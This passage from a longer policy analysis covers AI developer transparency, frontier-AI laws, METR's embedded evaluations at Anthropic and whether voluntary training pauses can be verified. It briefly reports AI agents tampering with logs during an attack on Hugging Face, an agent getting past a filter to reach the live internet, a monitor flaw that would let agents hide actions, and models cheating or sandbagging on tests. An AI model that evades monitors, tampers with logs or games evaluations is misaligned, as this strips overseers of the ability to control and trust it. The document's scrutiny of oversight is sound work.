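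The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the 2024 rise came from a change of method that let companies count information they first published in their reports to the index. Changes to the index also explain part of the fall in 2025. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the drop from 2024 would be roughly half as large.

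Some of the rest is probably a real retreat from disclosure. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that Stanford's broader AI Index for 2026 also found that developers rarely publish their training code.

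The index is of limited use for checking on a pause, because a company could score all 100 points while training a much larger model than its current flagship. The nine indicators on computing power cover such things as hardware, energy and the length of the final run, but they mostly describe a flagship model that the company has already built. One indicator does cover a roadmap of future models.

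### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025 for these models |
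| Models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | General-purpose models; stricter rules above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Published | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit | Summary of training data |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission |
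| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Internal use | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Little, if the model never reaches the market |
| Planned training runs | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Notice when a company knows a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |

The heavier duties in the three states fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so in practice they cover every major developer in the world. Only a few models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI roughly estimates that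 GPT-5 used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it below that threshold.

California's law was the first. It requires a company to publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, and a system card is enough if it contains the required information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large developer must include its assessment of catastrophic risks and mention any outside evaluators. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Amodei's admission therefore also applies to the legally required report, since the company writes it and makes the first decision about what to redact.

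The law's rule on internal use comes closest to requiring disclosure about a hidden model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are confidential, and according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation, the law exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on safety incidents.

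New York's legislature copied the framework and model report requirements from California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. But New York requires developers to report incidents much sooner. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs, so a similar attack in 2027 could well qualify if the model were above the threshold.

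Illinois goes further than either. The framework it requires must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that developers must review the risks before any significant internal use. From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is obeying the law. It must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

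The Illinois law could give some legal force to a voluntary pause. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, so if the framework included a six-month pause, training a model that the pause ruled out would break the law. But the developer could also rewrite the framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it would then have 30 days to publish the change and its justification. The public would at least learn that the developer had dropped the pause, though a yearly audit might come after the pause was over.

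The EU's law is the only one of the four that covers models still in training. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the 10²⁵ FLOP condition. Developers allocate chips in advance, so they will often know this before the run ends. The notice is not public and does not stop the run.

Companies have also been slow to obey the EU's rules. Developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training data, using the Commission's template. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. It reviewed five summaries from other developers, mostly small open-source teams, and all passed except Microsoft's, for its Phi model.

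The US government once had a rule better suited to checking a pause. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell federal officials about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned runs, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the three state laws replaced the requirement to report planned runs.

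In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would break no law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

### One model, from plan to release

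Together, these rules and habits give outsiders very different amounts of information at different stages of a model's life.

| Stage | What the public learns | What only a government learns | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whatever the company announces | In the EU, that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Budget, size, design, start date |
| Training | Usually nothing official | Reportable incidents | Compute used so far, early test results, abandoned runs |
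| Internal deployment | The general policy in the safety framework | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; incidents | What the model is working on, and how much it speeds up research |
| Testing | Nothing until release, unless the company or an evaluator publishes early | Results the company shares with officials | Tests the company leaves out |
| Release | System card, intended uses, price, and anything outsiders can test | Further technical documents, in the EU | For most closed models, size, compute and data |

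Suppose a large developer starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 February 2027. The developer finishes the run on 1 June, starts using the model for its own research the same day, and releases it on 1 October. The three state laws require the developer to publish a report on the model on 1 October, eight months after training began. If the developer assessed the risks of internal use in June, California might receive a summary in late August. The EU might learn of the model in February if the developer intended to sell it there.

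Suppose the developer had promised to pause from the start of February to the end of July. The whole training run and two months of internal use would fall within the pause, and the company would not have to publish a report on the model during that time. If it never released the model, it would never have to publish one. California's summary would describe the dangers of using the model but would not need to include the training start date.

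Companies sometimes announce plans voluntarily, as OpenAI did in May 2024 when it mentioned its next frontier model. Selling shares can also lead a company to disclose its plans. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a delay a month before Amodei announced it. But a company breaking a pause would have strong reasons to keep its plans secret.

Internal deployment may be the most important of these blind spots in 2026, because it is where AI helps build its successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds that outsiders rely mostly on benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much real research a model does. Outsiders have little evidence on whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, or how often its mistakes get past human reviewers. The paper recommends that companies record data such as how researchers spend their time, how they divide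 their computing power, and how often AI systems try to subvert their controls. A fall in the share of compute going to capabilities research would be a fairly good sign that a company was slowing down.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can know things that no agency knows, such as whether a training run has started. A large run is also hard to hide from staff because it can take hundreds of people, as GPT-4.5 did.

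California requires large developers to set up an internal channel through which employees can report dangers anonymously, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its response, and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. Illinois has similar rules, and employees there can also call a hotline run by the state's attorney general. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

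These rules are meant for safety concerns, and it is uncertain whether breaking a voluntary pause would count as one. Training a model is legal, and the employee might not be able to show that this model was dangerous. The employee's case would be clearer in Illinois if the company had put the pause in its framework, because the run would then break the law. Internal channels are also a poor way to report a run that senior management has approved. The hotline is better because someone outside the company answers it.

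An employee who goes to the press takes a bigger risk. The leaks about Orion came months after the event, and protecting employees who speak out might shorten that delay. A regulator would still find it hard to rely on them, since nobody can tell whether employees are silent because the company is keeping its promise or because they are afraid.

### The case for secrecy

OpenAI's first reason for secrecy, competition, is easy to believe. A company that publishes its training method gives its rivals free knowledge that may have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars to acquire. Business customers seem to encourage disclosure, because companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher on the transparency index than the rest. IBM discloses nearly everything and has stayed in business, but it isn't competing with OpenAI to build the most capable model.

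Safety is a better reason for withholding technical details than OpenAI's critics allowed. If publishing a method helps careless developers catch up, it speeds up the race that a pause is meant to stop. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could also help someone steal them. Illinois and California both want developers to protect unreleased weights, so it would be odd for the same laws to make developers publish their security measures in detail.

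Ben Schmidt was one of the first people to draw attention to OpenAI's omissions. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that outsiders need to know what is in the training data to find a model's biases and decide where not to use it. OpenAI built GPT-2's dataset by favouring web pages that Reddit users had voted for, and Schmidt easily found awful material in an open reconstruction of it. He also doubted that OpenAI had given all its reasons for withholding details, because hiding the data makes it harder for people to sue over the use of their work.

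Blankvoort and colleagues also think that developers became secretive partly to avoid liability. This is plausible given the size of the settlements. Anthropic settled one lawsuit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, according to Wan and colleagues. Avoiding liability is a good reason for a company to keep quiet about its data, but it doesn't justify the public allowing that secrecy.

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for some facts than for others. A rival could copy a company's training method if it learned the details, but if it learned only that the company had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would know roughly how much the company had spent and not how to get the same result. A run's start date and total compute are also the facts that someone checking a pause needs most. Publishing them for a large run might push a competitor to start a larger one. Under a pause, however, the competitor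 would have promised not to, and each side would have a reason to want the other's figures published.

Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Confidential reports would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the officials who read them, and the officials would need to understand them. Industry totals are safer for the companies but would be nearly useless for enforcing a pause. If five developers had promised to stop and the total kept rising, people would know that at least one had broken its promise, but not which one.

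## What can evaluators inside a company see and tell?

Confidential information about AI training helps the public only if somebody outside the company can read it and report what it means. METR has tried to do this by testing finished models, reviewing reports that companies wrote about themselves, and working for weeks with a company's internal data. Its researchers learn more when they have more access, but the company then wants to keep more of what they learn secret.

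### Testing a model or checking a report

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A test like this can teach outsiders a lot about one model, but the company chooses which model to hand over, and evaluators have to take some of its answers on trust.

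A company's own risk report can cover much more, including how its staff use models that nobody else has. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

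METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

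METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. If it had published only its conclusion about the risk, the public would not have learned that the company's argument was poor.

Few readers could have found these faults themselves, because the February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey, internal tests of research ability, and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

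Some reviews go less deep. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The METR team made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions. But a light review of a single document contains few trade secrets, so Anthropic's decision not to veto or redact this one is weak evidence of how it would treat a deeper review.

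### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigators had already worked inside OpenAI for six days after the attack on Hugging Face. At Anthropic, METR had from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The data included:

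- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas of work
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys
- documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to provide relevant data in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers met often with the METR team, collected data and ran analyses. METR therefore relied on the company it was assessing for help understanding the evidence, and outsiders could hardly have made sense of so much internal data without that help.

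The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

Progress had sped up by an estimated factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year, they would now be gaining 19, or plausibly between 15 and 28. METR concluded that the company had made roughly two years of progress in one.

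METR also made a broader judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores and not the possibility that the scores measure progress poorly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that METR's team also had disagreements.

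### How much of the speed comes from AI?

METR had reasons to expect no such acceleration. Researchers usually find each new improvement harder than the last, and much of AI progress has come from using more computing power. A company would probably need a large increase in some other input to double the rate of progress.

METR thought most of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put AI's share at about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was still using more compute, but steady growth in compute had also driven the slower progress of earlier years.

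Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a person can speed up without the whole company speeding up as much.

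A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half the time it takes to improve a model goes on work that people do with AI, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at their half, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

The even split is hypothetical, but with it the staff's figure of 12 and METR's figure of about 2 could both be right. The people polled may also exaggerate. Respondents to a separate survey of AI use (METR, 2026) reported working a median of three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

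In interviews, staff gave METR the less dramatic account that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals.

### The models nobody outside had seen

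The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models, labelled Models 2 to 4. The company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. No American law would have required it to publish those dates.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 because it added newer models that were still unreleased. Zvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A careful outside analyst could have used the right method and still underestimated the acceleration.

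METR listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It might be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The estimate might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because gains on the AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

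METR was not confident in its forecast. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in compute, data or new methods over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as more data arrived. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so readers cannot judge whether METR's doubts were justified.

### What Anthropic had said earlier

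Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to measure further gains. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi.

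METR's figure of about 2 seems to contradict the August report, but the two compare different things. Anthropic was comparing its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it

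2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be

So Anthropic's statement could have been true even by October, based on METR's central figures. METR still found the public report misleading. After reading it, a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

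The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions when AI speeds up research enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in a post that Zvi quotes. Based on her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

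In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, had come close to METR's answer from outside Anthropic by using a figure the company had published. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculated from this that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the calculation assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. If programmers now use twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work. Kwa was also estimating the output of individual researchers, which can double without doubling the company's progress.

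### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

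Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Readers can question the benchmark estimate, but they cannot know whether another researcher would have drawn the same conclusion from the rest of the evidence.

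Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

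McCandlish's defence is convincing for training methods but weaker for the size of the speed-up, which gives a rival nothing to copy. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. Some of those estimates may have revealed which part of the work was improving, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if there would otherwise have been no report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full report without Anthropic's rivals seeing it.

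### Who may look, and who may publish

Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms for a separate project. On 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Amodei had called for such embedded evaluators in September and later wanted the law to require them. McCandlish wrote that the study of AI research began well before this arrangement and was not part of it.

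NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's team of six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly criticise those redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

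Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on testing whether models behave as intended.

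Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought a significant say over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the two sides kept getting stuck because the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

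The new terms are a clear improvement on a veto, but their value depends heavily on how Anthropic interprets the permitted redactions. The exemption for "model architecture" could cover only a few design details or much of what explains a sudden gain in capability. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* refers to "certain" architecture details, which suggests the narrower reading.

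Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors, while Anthropic chose METR and negotiated what METR's staff may see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

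METR takes donations but is not paid by the companies it assesses, which makes it more independent than a hired auditor. However, it accepts free access to their models and needs their goodwill to work inside them. Access also doesn't guarantee good work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

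OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the report noted every redaction important to its conclusions. But the study of AI research covers only Anthropic, and there is no comparable public estimate of the speedup at OpenAI or Google.

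### Must the evidence be public?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of having outsiders "verify" or "audit" AI companies was premature. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to test it. According to Cotra, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training how to do well on such tests.

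She therefore wanted outside investigators to act more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about the danger, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as possible. The public would still have to trust them not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. In time, the evidence could support safety standards for the whole industry, including in other countries.

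Cotra gave three reasons for publishing. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them. They rarely share that much in private, because sharing with competitors is awkward and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could join the debate. People could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

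METR's May review supports Cotra's last point, because its readers could learn what was wrong with the staff survey and decide for themselves how much it mattered. Cotra had accepted that evaluators would never be able to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which she helped to write, left out the team's prompts and code, but she thought a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as she could. Readers of the November Anthropic study can't interpret its findings that well, and the study falls well short of her standard, as METR itself admitted.

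The main objection to Cotra's argument is McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap, which applies more to some kinds of evidence than to others. If Anthropic published how it monitors its agents, other companies could become safer without becoming much faster. But evidence about what is speeding up AI research often also shows rivals how to speed up their own, so Cotra's standard is hardest to meet on the question METR was studying.

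Companies might also show evaluators less if they expected everything the evaluators saw to become public. Anthropic withheld a few things from METR even though it could redact anything it wanted. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between seeing more and publishing more. A second team with the same access could check METR's judgement while keeping the information confidential, but this would not help safety researchers at other companies or scientists at universities.

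Cotra's argument is also stronger for claims about risk than for promises about conduct. Checking whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors does not require a settled science of how people might lose control of AI. An evaluator with access to the company's records could look up when training ended and what staff then used the model for. The company and the evaluator would still have to agree on which models and which research the wait covers.

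## Could anyone tell that a pause was being kept?

Verifying a pause means getting good evidence that developers are keeping it, without relying on their word. This requires a stated limit exact enough to check, an observable sign that someone has broken it, and an observer all the parties trust. Suppose several companies agree not to start any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The sign of a breach might be tens of thousands of chips working for weeks on an unreported job, and the observer might be an inspector whom every company lets into its data centres.

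The observer also has to notice a breach in time. In the earlier game between two developers, cheating on a six-month pause benefited the cheater if it stayed hidden for more than four months. For a six-week pause, the threshold would be four weeks. One version of *Coordinated Pausing* is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure to make developers comply, but the public can't pressure a company over a breach it hasn't heard about.

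The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause but included almost none of this. It did not define its limit numerically, say what would indicate a breach, or assign anyone to check whether the laboratories had stopped. If every company had announced in April 2023 that it was complying, each would have had to take the others' word for it or wait for a leak.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is easier to judge because it concerns one definite event, the start of a training run. The company described the delay twice, once in its share prospectus of 26 October 2026, which listed it among the risks to investors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the model's weights and other intellectual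 property.

Five weeks later, in his second essay, Amodei gave the length of the delay as at least six weeks and its dates as November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei gave better alignment as another reason for the delay and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

The two accounts are compatible. If both documents describe the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes, the run had not begun when the prospectus appeared, and even its original start date was still to come, although NDTV's report opens by saying that Anthropic "paused training". The main difference is that Anthropic cited the delay in October to warn that safety work might cost revenue and let competitors get ahead, and in November as an example for Congress to follow. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would take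 no unilateral steps to pace itself except admitting embedded evaluators. By the end of November the company had also volunteered to wait 14 days before using new models in capabilities research, so the prospectus was a poor guide to what it would do next.

Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also kept serving customers and releasing models, so its data centres probably stayed busy and drew about as much power as before. It was moving more than 100 of its about 5,300 employees, roughly 2%, to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. An outsider watching the buildings or the electricity supply would have seen little difference.

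Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. A move from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). Amodei promised a longer delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied.

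METR's embedded evaluators could also audit this calendar, despite Tech Trenches' claim that only Anthropic could. They could compare the old plan with the actual start date and publish the result in one sentence, which would hardly help a rival. Unless they do, the public has to rely on what Anthropic says.

The prospectus is somewhat better evidence than an essay, because a company that makes false statements to investors in a prospectus risks legal action. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, believes for this reason that the company really did delay something. The inference is fair, but in the relevant passage Anthropic claims only that it had recently chosen a delay of more than a month. The January date came later, in the essay. The law against such false statements also exists to protect investors, who would probably gain if Anthropic secretly started early and so would have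 little reason to sue.

A company preparing to sell shares also has good reason to mention every risk it can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, as saying that such sprawling lists are common. The legal risk makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but it reveals little about how long the delay lasted or what else the company trained in the meantime.

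### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped more kinds of work than Anthropic did, for shorter periods, and told the public late. Right after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release.

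On that date the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It was also holding back many jobs involving Astra, then an unreleased model, until it could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI acknowledged in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

The August post gives no dates for the two weeks and describes them in the past tense, so the pause was apparently over before the public heard of it. The pauses are also hard to count. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) calls the September stop the second in three months and dates the first to July, but OpenAI's post describes several overlapping stops in July and August.

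The September pause is better documented. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the filter meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and decided not to resume training the model involved. It then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause was to last until OpenAI had checked the repair and attacked its own systems to look for other gaps.

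OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company restarted training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure evidently counts from 20 September, although OpenAI widened the pause only after that date. The public knew about the pause for its last six days, then went 22 days without knowing it had ended, so anyone who cited OpenAI in mid-October as a leading developer that had stopped training would have been wrong.

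It is also unclear how much training stopped. The words "with tool-use" may apply to training as well as inference. If they do, pretraining could have continued, because a model uses no tools while it learns to predict text. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned reinforcement learning and internal use of its models but not pretraining, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

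All the dates for the pause and the restart come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August, when some of the summer's stops were probably in force, but they were there to examine its system for monitoring agents, not to check what it was training. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Gaps in a company's internal records matter because an evaluator checking a pause would also depend on those records.

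One piece of evidence from the September pause does come from outside OpenAI. While testing its defences, the company found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the Brotli project has since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim that it did serious security work, but it doesn't show that the company had stopped training.

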